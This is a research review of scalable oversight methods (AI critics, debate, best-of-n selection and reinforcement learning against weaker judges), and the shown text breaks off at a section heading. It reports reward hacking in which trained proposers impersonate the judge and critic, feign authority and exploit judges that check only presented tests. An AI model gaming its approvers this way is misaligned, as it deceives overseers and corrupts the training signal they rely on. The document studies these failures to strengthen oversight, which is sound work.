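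Invented flaws may also be becoming a smaller problem than missed ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses models as judges, the critic in one pairing of Gemini models objected to only one of 75 correct answers but endorsed ten of 45 wrong ones. When the concern is approval gaming, endorsing a wrong answer is the worse error.

### When bad critiques do harm

A misleading critique can hurt a model as well as a human rater. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model criticised a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. The larger model had four attempts at each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. It solved 74.7% of the questions without critiques and 77.3% with them. When the researchers chose critiques that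 had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the figure fell to 68.2%.

This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because the researchers attached one chosen critique to all four answers, including answers it wasn't written for. A critique chosen at random and reused in the same way also lowered the score, to 72.2%, so the reuse caused some of the damage. With a single attempt, the bad critiques did no harm. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model scored 81.6% with even the worst critiques and 72.3% without any, both with four attempts. A reminder to reread the instructions may help on that test even if the rest of the critique is wrong.

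Jin and colleagues then trained the larger model to answer as it would after reading a good critique, but without seeing one. Its average accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. They counted a critique as good only if it led to a correct revision and passed a check for relevance. Checking whether a revision is correct requires an answer key, as does all the training in *Critique-RL*, so neither method could be used unchanged on actions that nobody knows how to grade.

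### From better ratings to better agents

The human studies all asked people to judge existing outputs. They give fairly good evidence that critics help people find more flaws, and weaker evidence that the right kind of help makes people's verdicts more accurate. They cannot show whether an agent trained on the assisted ratings would game those ratings less. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would train one model on ratings from people with critics and another on ratings from people without, then compare the code the two models write. They considered this too expensive, and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong, because critics may remove some human biases but add consistent ones of their own.

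Testing a critic on a fixed set of outputs can hide such a bias. Suppose a critic catches every program that hard-codes its answers but misses those that read the answers from a separate file. If only one hack in fifty uses a file, the critic will catch 98% of the hacks in a study. An agent trained on the assisted ratings will then lose reward for hard-coding answers but not for reading them from a file, so file-reading will become more common. If raters have also learned to check less carefully when the critic reports nothing, they may approve file-reading programs that they would have caught alone.

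Saunders and colleagues came closest to testing this, without training anything. They had the model write several summaries and a critique of each, asked people how serious each criticism was, and kept the summary with the least serious criticism. Choosing from four summaries gave better results than choosing from two. Choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four, though the data were noisy. They concluded that their critics were not robust enough to select outputs this way.

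## Debate with fixed answers: when weak judges become more accurate

Most experiments on debate also use fixed outputs. Debaters argue about a question that has an answer key, a judge gives a verdict, and researchers count how often the verdict is right. If debate doesn't make judges more accurate under these conditions, it is unlikely to help in training, where the proposer learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

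### The record before 2026

The first tests with human judges found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. People did better when they also saw quotations chosen to support each answer, but adding a written argument for each answer didn't help further.

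The writers had prepared these arguments independently, so they had not rebutted each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges who saw the quotations and both rounds of argument chose the right answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the quotations. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

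Results improved when researchers hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), skilled human debaters who had read the story helped judges who hadn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters and gave them a tool that marked genuine quotations. With debate, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

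Part of this gain comes from finding evidence, since the debaters show the judge passages it couldn't otherwise read. An approver who can see the whole program needs a different kind of help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks in mathematics, science and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering the question themselves, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without it. More rounds of argument made no significant difference on any kind of task.

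### Consultancy as a baseline

Debate beat consultancy on every task that Kenton and colleagues tried, but consultancy may be easy to beat. In its original form, from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge can question the consultant, and the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes every consultant therefore scores 50%, however good the consultant is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday oversight, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, but a deployed model isn't assigned the wrong answer half the time.

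Researchers have changed the baseline in two ways. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's, so any further gain from debate must come from refutation. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to how an agent submits an action for approval, since the agent presumably proposes something it expects to defend well.

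Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy were about as likely to believe a consultant who had chosen the wrong answer as one who had chosen the right answer. In open debate, where one debater chooses an answer and a second must oppose it, judges rejected wrong answers much more often. They also rejected more of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no better and sometimes worse. Open debate could still be the better choice for approval training, because endorsing a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

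Some of the right answers were probably lost because the opposing debater had to attack every answer, even when it was correct.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed this requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their proposer writes an answer, and a critic of the same strength says whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the same proposer defends its answer without a critic. In both formats the judge sees the problem and the full answer.

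The tasks came from competitive programming, where a program has to pass hidden tests, and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Each of the five pairings combined a stronger and a weaker model from one family.

Most of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge could score well on accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore measured macro-F1. For one class of answers, such as the correct ones, the F1 score is

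$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct answers that the judge endorses, $FP$ the number of wrong answers it endorses, and $FN$ the number of correct answers it rejects. The F1 score for wrong answers counts the wrong answers that the judge rejects as $TP$ and swaps $FP$ and $FN$. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 74 out of 100 answers are correct, a judge that endorses all 100 has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of 0.43, because its F1 score for wrong answers is zero.

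Debate raised macro-F1 substantially in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. The error columns show percentages of all the judge's verdicts, first under consultancy and then under debate.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers endorsed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
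| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 |

Macro-F1 gives "yes" and "no" verdicts equal weight, so a critic could in principle raise it just by making an agreeable judge answer "no" more often. The error counts rule out this explanation for the three successful pairings. With the larger Qwen models, the judge endorsed about 73 fewer wrong answers per thousand verdicts without rejecting more right ones, and its accuracy rose from 80.5% to 87.9%.

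The judges still endorsed many wrong answers. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and the judge endorsed about a third of those after a debate. The Opus judge endorsed nearly half of the wrong grids. An agent trained on these verdicts could still exploit many errors.

### What produces the gain

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it saw the later speeches, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. With the larger Qwen models, one critique and a verdict cost about 2 cents per problem, while a full debate cost 6 cents. A developer scoring a fixed action could therefore reasonably have the judge decide after the first critique.

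Rebuttals could matter more when models learn from the judge's verdicts. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, letting the proposer answer its critic helped when the researchers had deliberately weakened the judge.

The critic also uses more compute than consultancy, so Elasky and colleagues tried using extra compute for a second consultant, who independently wrote and defended another answer. This gave the judge more to read but no reason to doubt the first answer. In the two Qwen pairings, the only ones they tested this way, macro-F1 didn't change significantly with the larger models and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller ones.

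The size of the gain depends on how well the judge does without a critic. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing sometimes responded by reporting bugs that didn't exist. In one case, it rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed, claiming that a line would overwrite the end of a list, although the line just before it prevents this.

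When Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 under consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 under debate. Debate's gain over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they treat the lower figure as the reliable one for this pairing. They didn't rerun the logic pairings, so those gains may be inflated too. But the simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge more often failed to put its verdict in the required format.

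Using a stronger judge had a similar effect. When the larger Qwen model judged debates between copies of itself under the original instructions, the gain over consultancy was only 3.3 points. With the simpler instructions as well, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. A developer who can run a strong critic should therefore also try that model as the judge. In this experiment, the strong model judging alone scored 0.801, the weak judge with one critique from the strong model scored 0.846, and the strong judge with a critique scored no higher than that.

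### The two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to what they call a usable advantage. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

The first condition requires the critic to be better than the judge at checking answers, since otherwise it can't help the judge. Advocates of debate often point out that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but this isn't enough. It was true of the stronger model in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's published counts give a macro-F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the judge alone. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic was ahead by 0.7 points, and in the gpt-oss pairing it was slightly behind.

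A judge's own skill at the task doesn't predict how much debate helps it. Debate helped Gemini 3 Flash a great deal on the logic puzzles, though it solved only 12.5% of them by itself. The smaller gpt-oss model solved 59% of the programming problems by itself and got no benefit from debate.

On a problem called "Construct a tree", a critic helped the judge find a bug. The program has to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program accepted any $s$ from $n$ upward, although the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, tried one trivial case and endorsed the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge then worked out for itself that a tree with three nodes has a sum of at least 5, tested the program with $n=3$ and $s=3$,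 and saw that it accepted the impossible request.

By contrast, the gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. A program printed 4 instead of 1 for the input 0, and the critic named that input. The judge responded with a table in which the program had a special case for 0 and printed 1, but the program contains no such case. The judge endorsed the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common each kind of behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. These are the rates among correct verdicts:

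| Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and first critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% | 67% | 53% |

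In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked less after a critic responded, much as a human rater might defer to an AI assistant. Nobody checked Claude's labels by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 67% to 16%.

Judges that check an answer can still miss errors by checking only what the debaters present. When judges wrongly endorsed a logic answer, they had almost always accepted the proposer's rule and confirmed only that the grid followed it. On code, between 35% and 70% of the wrong endorsements came from judges who ran only the test cases the debaters had mentioned. An agent could exploit this habit by presenting its action with a few well-chosen tests.

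It isn't clear that both conditions are necessary. They held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. The transcripts show that judges did some real checking, but simply copying a good critic might have produced much the same scores. The difference would matter in training, because anything that misleads the critic can also mislead a judge that copies it.

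### Whether people use debates better

Human judges may meet the conditions more easily than weak models do. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. They first recorded participants' opinions and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. The share who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

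An accuracy of 57.6% is still not much better than guessing, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. But the result agrees with *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Carro and colleagues' result also fits the first condition, since their debaters presumably knew far more about the topics than the people judging them.

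Models that judged the same debates did not consistently become more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be chance. Combining judges helped people more than models. When Carro and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy after debate reached 65.3%. For a panel of copies of one model, no pooling method significantly improved on debate's effect. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding brought no further improvement.

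A judge too weak to assess a debate might do better with a cooperative format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two models work through their disagreement step by step and present the result. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 points on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8. When used for approval, this format makes the judge rely on the two models' agreement, which is of little use if they share a mistake.

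### Auditing an approver before training

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before using debate to assign rewards. For an action approver, a developer could collect actions the agent has proposed and have experts mark each as good or bad. The critic and the approver would then judge the actions separately, and the approver would judge them again with the critic's first message. If the critic is no more accurate than the approver alone, adding it is probably a waste of money. If the critic is more accurate but the assisted approver doesn't improve, the approver isn't using the critic's message.

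The developer should also plant some false critiques, because otherwise an approver that just copies a good critic will pass. For example, an agent might write ten sound tests for a sorting program, and the planted critique might claim that none of them includes a repeated number. An approver that checks the tests will find the repeated number and approve them, while one that defers to the critic will reject them. The developer could also plant false praise by having the critic endorse ten copies of the same easy test.

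Such a sample can't be very small. With about 120 puzzles in the logic experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the Gemini gain ran from 6 to 23 points. Bad actions matter most here, and if one proposed action in twenty is bad, a thousand labelled actions will include about fifty bad ones.

Getting trustworthy labels may be harder than getting enough of them. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that debate seemed to make the judge much worse. With debate, the judge endorsed 90% of the answers that the tests marked wrong, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. They traced the problem to the benchmark. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, but its tests expected one date fewer, so they failed programs that followed the instructions. An automated review flagged problems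 in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

Programming tasks at least have specifications that somebody can repair. Two experts may reasonably disagree about whether an agent should contact a supplier before checking the stock, and an audit would count one of those opinions as the approver's error. Elasky and colleagues present the transfer to experimental design or long-term planning only as a hypothesis.

The audit also covers only the actions the agent proposes at the time. Training will change the mix of actions, so a developer would have to keep labeling new samples and drop or replace the critic when its advantage disappears.

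## Selecting the answers that best convince the judge

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs, can reveal overrated actions that are too rare to show up in an audit of typical actions. If the judge reliably overrates some kind of bad answer, that kind wins more often as $n$ grows, even though the model hasn't changed. When scores rise and the share of correct answers falls, the judge is rewarding something that the model could learn to exploit during training.

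### How hard selection pushes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters, and smaller reward models learned from its preferences. The researchers then selected outputs by a small model's score and checked them against the gold model. As $n$ grew, the gold score rose at first and later fell. The curve fitted

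$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where the KL divergence is between the model's outputs with and without selection, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. True quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. Choosing the best of ten gives a KL divergence of only 1.4, the best of a thousand gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives 10.

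Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than selection for the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. But when Gao and colleagues compared outputs with equal scores from the small reward model, the gold scores were fairly similar under both methods. This is the main reason to treat selection as a low-compute preview of training.

The amount of preference data limits how much selection can help. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, more selection brings no further benefit and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum improvement by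 only about 40%. The law covers reward models trained on comparisons, so it can't be used to choose a safe value of $n$ for a language model that is only prompted to judge.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Earlier debate studies also used best-of-n, but they used it to make debaters more persuasive and measured whether the judge reached the right verdict. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), of Arcadia Alignment, measured how often the selected solution was correct. This is closer to what matters in training, because a judge can make many mistakes and still improve the proposer as long as it tends to score better solutions higher.

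For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged every complete exchange by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

The tree lets the researchers change the pressure on each player without generating anything new. Suppose a solution has rank $r$ out of $N$, with rank $N$ for the highest score. If the proposer draws $n$ solutions from the pool, with replacement, and keeps the best, it selects this one with probability

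$$P_n(r)=\Big(\frac{r}{N}\Big)^{n}-\Big(\frac{r-1}{N}\Big)^{n}$$

With 50 solutions and $n=10$, the top solution wins 18% of the time and one of the top five wins 65% of the time.

The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed, because it wants the judge's score to be low. Selection therefore works from the inside out:

1. For each solution, the critic chooses the most damaging of $m$ critiques.
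2. The solution's value is the judge's expected score after that choice.
3. The proposer chooses the solution with the highest value among $n$.

If there is a rebuttal, the proposer first chooses among rebuttals to each critique. Setting $m=1$ gives an unoptimized critic, which means averaging the judge's score over all 50 critiques of a solution rather than relying on the score from a single critique.

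In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters, with its hidden reasoning turned off, and Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma4-12B as judges. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (writing mathematical proofs that the Lean proof checker accepts). Sonnet answered each question correctly in between 5% and 60% of its attempts.

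A full tree took about 52,500 debater calls and cost roughly 500 dollars per question, plus 3 dollars for judging. Rebuttals account for most of this cost. A tree with only solutions and critiques needs 2,550 calls, which would cost about 25 dollars at the same price per call.

### What happened to accuracy

With no critic, selecting more strongly for answers that convinced the judge raised its scores on both LiveCodeBench and the puzzles. The share of correct programs fell on LiveCodeBench, while accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points. So the same weak judge can be useful for selecting answers on one kind of task and misleading on another.

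Adding a critic reduced the problem on LiveCodeBench and the Lean proofs. The judge's scores went down and the share of correct solutions went up. The critic was told never to concede that a solution was right, so it attacked correct solutions too. This did less damage than one might expect, because selection depends only on the solutions' relative ranking.

A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which used fixed answers, found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. On the Lean proofs, a rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the judge more approving. This may be because a proof often passes or fails on details such as whether a lemma exists in Lean's library. The proposer can insist that the lemma exists, and a judge without access to the library can't check.

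More debate also means more text, so Gould and colleagues gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean. On LiveCodeBench, they also let the judge reason before its verdict, which mainly helped when there was no critic.

Optimizing the critic, by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of using its ordinary output, made no detectable difference to accuracy in any of the three domains. Optimizing the rebuttals also left accuracy about the same. A second sample of 30 questions, drawn at random from those that Sonnet sometimes solved and sometimes failed, showed similar trends. However, the confidence intervals are wide, so these results don't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

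### Why a harsher critic may add nothing

Suppose a proposer has written two programs, one correct and one wrong, and a critic can make either of two criticisms of each. The judge's scores are:

| Program | No critique | Milder critique | Harsher critique | Average after critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Wrong | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Without a critic, selection picks the wrong program because the judge gives it 0.85 and the correct one 0.70. After a critique, the correct program has the higher average score, 0.64 against 0.55. It also scores higher after the harsher critique, 0.60 against 0.30. Optimizing the critic widens the gap but can't improve the choice, because selection already picked the correct program using the average scores.

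If the judge sees one randomly chosen critique of each program, half the time the wrong program gets the milder critique, scores 0.80 and wins. With two random critiques of each, the wrong program wins a quarter of the time, whether the developer averages the two scores or keeps the lower one.

A follow-up analysis in the comments on the post by Gould and colleagues found much the same in their data. It separated the benefit of averaging over more critiques from the benefit of searching for the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, but searching had very little, except on LiveCodeBench when the debate included a rebuttal.

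An optimized critic should help when serious criticisms are rare. If only one critique in ten lowers the wrong program's score to 0.30 and the rest leave it at 0.80, its average score is 0.75 and it beats the correct program again. The harshest critique still exposes the wrong program. But a developer who goes by the harshest critique will choose the wrong program if the critic can invent a flaw in the correct one that lowers its score to 0.20.

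A toy experiment with images also suggests that averaging can provide much of the benefit usually credited to an opponent. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a weak judge classifies a picture after seeing four of its 36 cells. An agent names a class and chooses cells to support it, either alone or with an adversary choosing half of them. The experimenters varied the optimization pressure with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best.

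As selection for convincing answers grew stronger, the rate at which an unopposed agent named the true class fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six versions of the image sets. Accuracy stayed roughly level when the agent faced an adversary. However, debate was never more than 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's opinion over every possible choice of four cells, which involves no opponent. When the judge learned from the evidence that agents showed it, debate no longer had an advantage over the unopposed agent.

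Images are a favorable test for averaging, because a few random cells usually reveal something about the picture, whereas random lines of a long program may give no sign of its one bug. Still, a developer who has the compute for ten critiques of an action should probably try averaging the approver's ten scores before building a critic that searches for the most damaging objection.

### Counterexamples the critic can barely compute

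Results differed between questions in ways the averages don't show. Critic optimization helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, and Gould and colleagues attribute this to numerical counterexamples, which were at the limit of what the critic could work out.

One of these problems asks for a program that computes the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every node of a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$, starting at the centre. The proposer guessed the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$, which gives the correct answer of 20 for the sample with two arms of length two. For two arms of length one, it gives 6. A weak critique tried this case, also got 6 and concluded that the formula had matched by accident. The judge gave the program 0.59. A stronger critique asserted that the right answer was 4, and the judge's score fell to 0.

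The right answer is 5. The first step reaches one of the two ends. From there, each trip back to the centre and out again takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other end, so the walk needs four more steps on average. The formula is therefore wrong. The stronger critique was right to reject it, but the number the critique gave was also wrong. The judge had to answer in a single word and seems to have accepted that number without checking it. A confident miscalculation could presumably lead the judge to reject a correct program just as easily. An approver who could run a short simulation of the walk would catch both mistakes.

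On another problem, about buying machines within a budget, optimizing the critic made the selection worse. The wrong program used a search method that works only if costs fall steadily and then rise. The strongest critique identified this weakness, but its "concrete failing case" ended by stating that the program got that case right. The critic could apparently identify the kind of mistake to look for but couldn't produce an example of it.

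Turning off the debaters' hidden reasoning probably made this worse. The judge could see all of the critics' reasoning, and critics often raised a few supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. Gould and colleagues point out that the judge had reason to distrust them by then. A critic that could reason privately and report only its best objection might benefit more from optimization.

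### Habits that selection cannot find

Gould and colleagues treat success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for a debate protocol to work in training. They think best-of-ten applies enough pressure to be informative, since the proposer's win rate changed by more than 20 points and accuracy sometimes fell. This pressure is still mild compared with a long training run. In some of their results with a critic, accuracy began to level off or fall as selection became stronger, which may mean the proposer was beginning to exploit the critic's weaknesses as well. A larger $n$ would help test this, but the estimates get noisier as selection concentrates on a few solutions in a fixed pool.

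The method also makes it hard to use a judge that reasons before scoring, as real approvers probably will. Ranking 50 solutions requires finely graded scores, which the researchers took from the probabilities of a one-word answer. A judge that reasons first would have to judge each exchange many times, and many solutions would tie. The researchers also didn't test how much the results depend on the debaters' instructions. Finally, they used 28 questions with checkable answers, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about actions whose value the approver has to forecast.

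The most important limit of selection is that it treats every question separately. It can pick a misleading answer that the model has already written, but it doesn't make the model more likely to use the same trick on the next question. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that convinces the judge on any question. A pool of 50 answers has only about a 5% chance of including it, so the phrase would hardly affect the results. With reinforcement learning, the model can pick up the phrase after producing it only a few times, because each reward makes the phrase more likely on all later questions.

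Such habits have appeared in training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer against a judge with no critic, the proposer began inserting comments impersonating the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Critics may need to adapt to such changes. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic.

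## Reinforcement learning against a debate-assisted judge

To find out what a proposer learns from a judge's verdicts, researchers have to train it on those verdicts and check its answers against an answer key. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* earlier trained debaters against copies of themselves, and judges who read their debates became more accurate, which a previous attempt at such training had failed to achieve. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers, which were wrong half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether training improved a model's own answers.

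The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure this, and they are the most direct evidence that an assisted judge is harder to game.

### One model in both roles

A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both proposer and critic. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays fixed during training. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge can solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The proposer starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of the training a weaker model judges a stronger one. In the debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

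Each debate has four steps:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes on whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

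Each training batch is split about evenly between the proposer and critic roles. To train the proposer, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each gets its own critique and verdict. To train the critic, the model writes several critiques of one solution. Training can then compare outputs from the same starting point.

Kenton and colleagues compared rewards from debate with rewards from the same judge without a critic and with rewards from the answer key, which give an approximate ceiling.

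After training, Kenton and colleagues would use only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic and any later turns, so they don't mind if the critic lies, provided that the proposer improves. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney", but a prosecutor might be a better comparison, since the critic argues against every solution.

### Accuracy and the judge's performance

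A judge that approves everything can look accurate when most answers are correct, so Kenton and colleagues measure its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which can be written as

$$\mathrm{MCC}=(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of solutions that are correct, $a$ and $b$ are the judge's approval rates for correct and wrong solutions, and $q$ is its overall approval rate. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. The researchers count a fall in this score during training as reward hacking.

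These are the results on problems the model had not trained on:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stays level |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Stays level |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the judge alone and the answer key, or about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key could see only the reward, which would suggest that training was going well.

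When the judge worked alone, its MCC fell steadily. The proposer impersonated the judge and the critic in nearly all its answers. It also relied on shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one late example, a secretary receives nine letters during the day, in order, each placed on top of the pile, and types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either done or still on the pile, and answered $2^7=128$. This assumes that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first in the afternoon, but it may have been typed before lunch or may arrive later. The correct answer is 704. The solution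 also included invented approval from an absent critic ("Bob can't find flaws") and from the judge, and repeated that its answer was an easy win. The actual judge restated the faulty argument and approved it.

When a real critic was present, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation didn't develop. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression and used a boundary value that no permitted numbers can reach. The critic pointed this out in a short paragraph, and the judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the solution. The proposer still took shortcuts late in training, but the critic might now point them out.

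The size of the gain is uncertain. The comparison pools three runs with the judge alone and four with debate, which used different word limits and instructions for the critic. Only one run used the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to one problem as independent.

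The debate runs also trained the proposer more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch was used to improve the proposer's solutions. Slower training alone would delay hacking, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because debate also reached a higher peak, and its accuracy levelled off by about 40% of the way through training and didn't fall afterwards. A judge-only run at the same reduced learning rate would make the comparison much cleaner.

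Nobody knows why accuracy with debate stayed below accuracy with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues played earlier versions of each debater against later ones and found that the critic had roughly stopped improving after a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40%.

### Hacks that carry over to new problems

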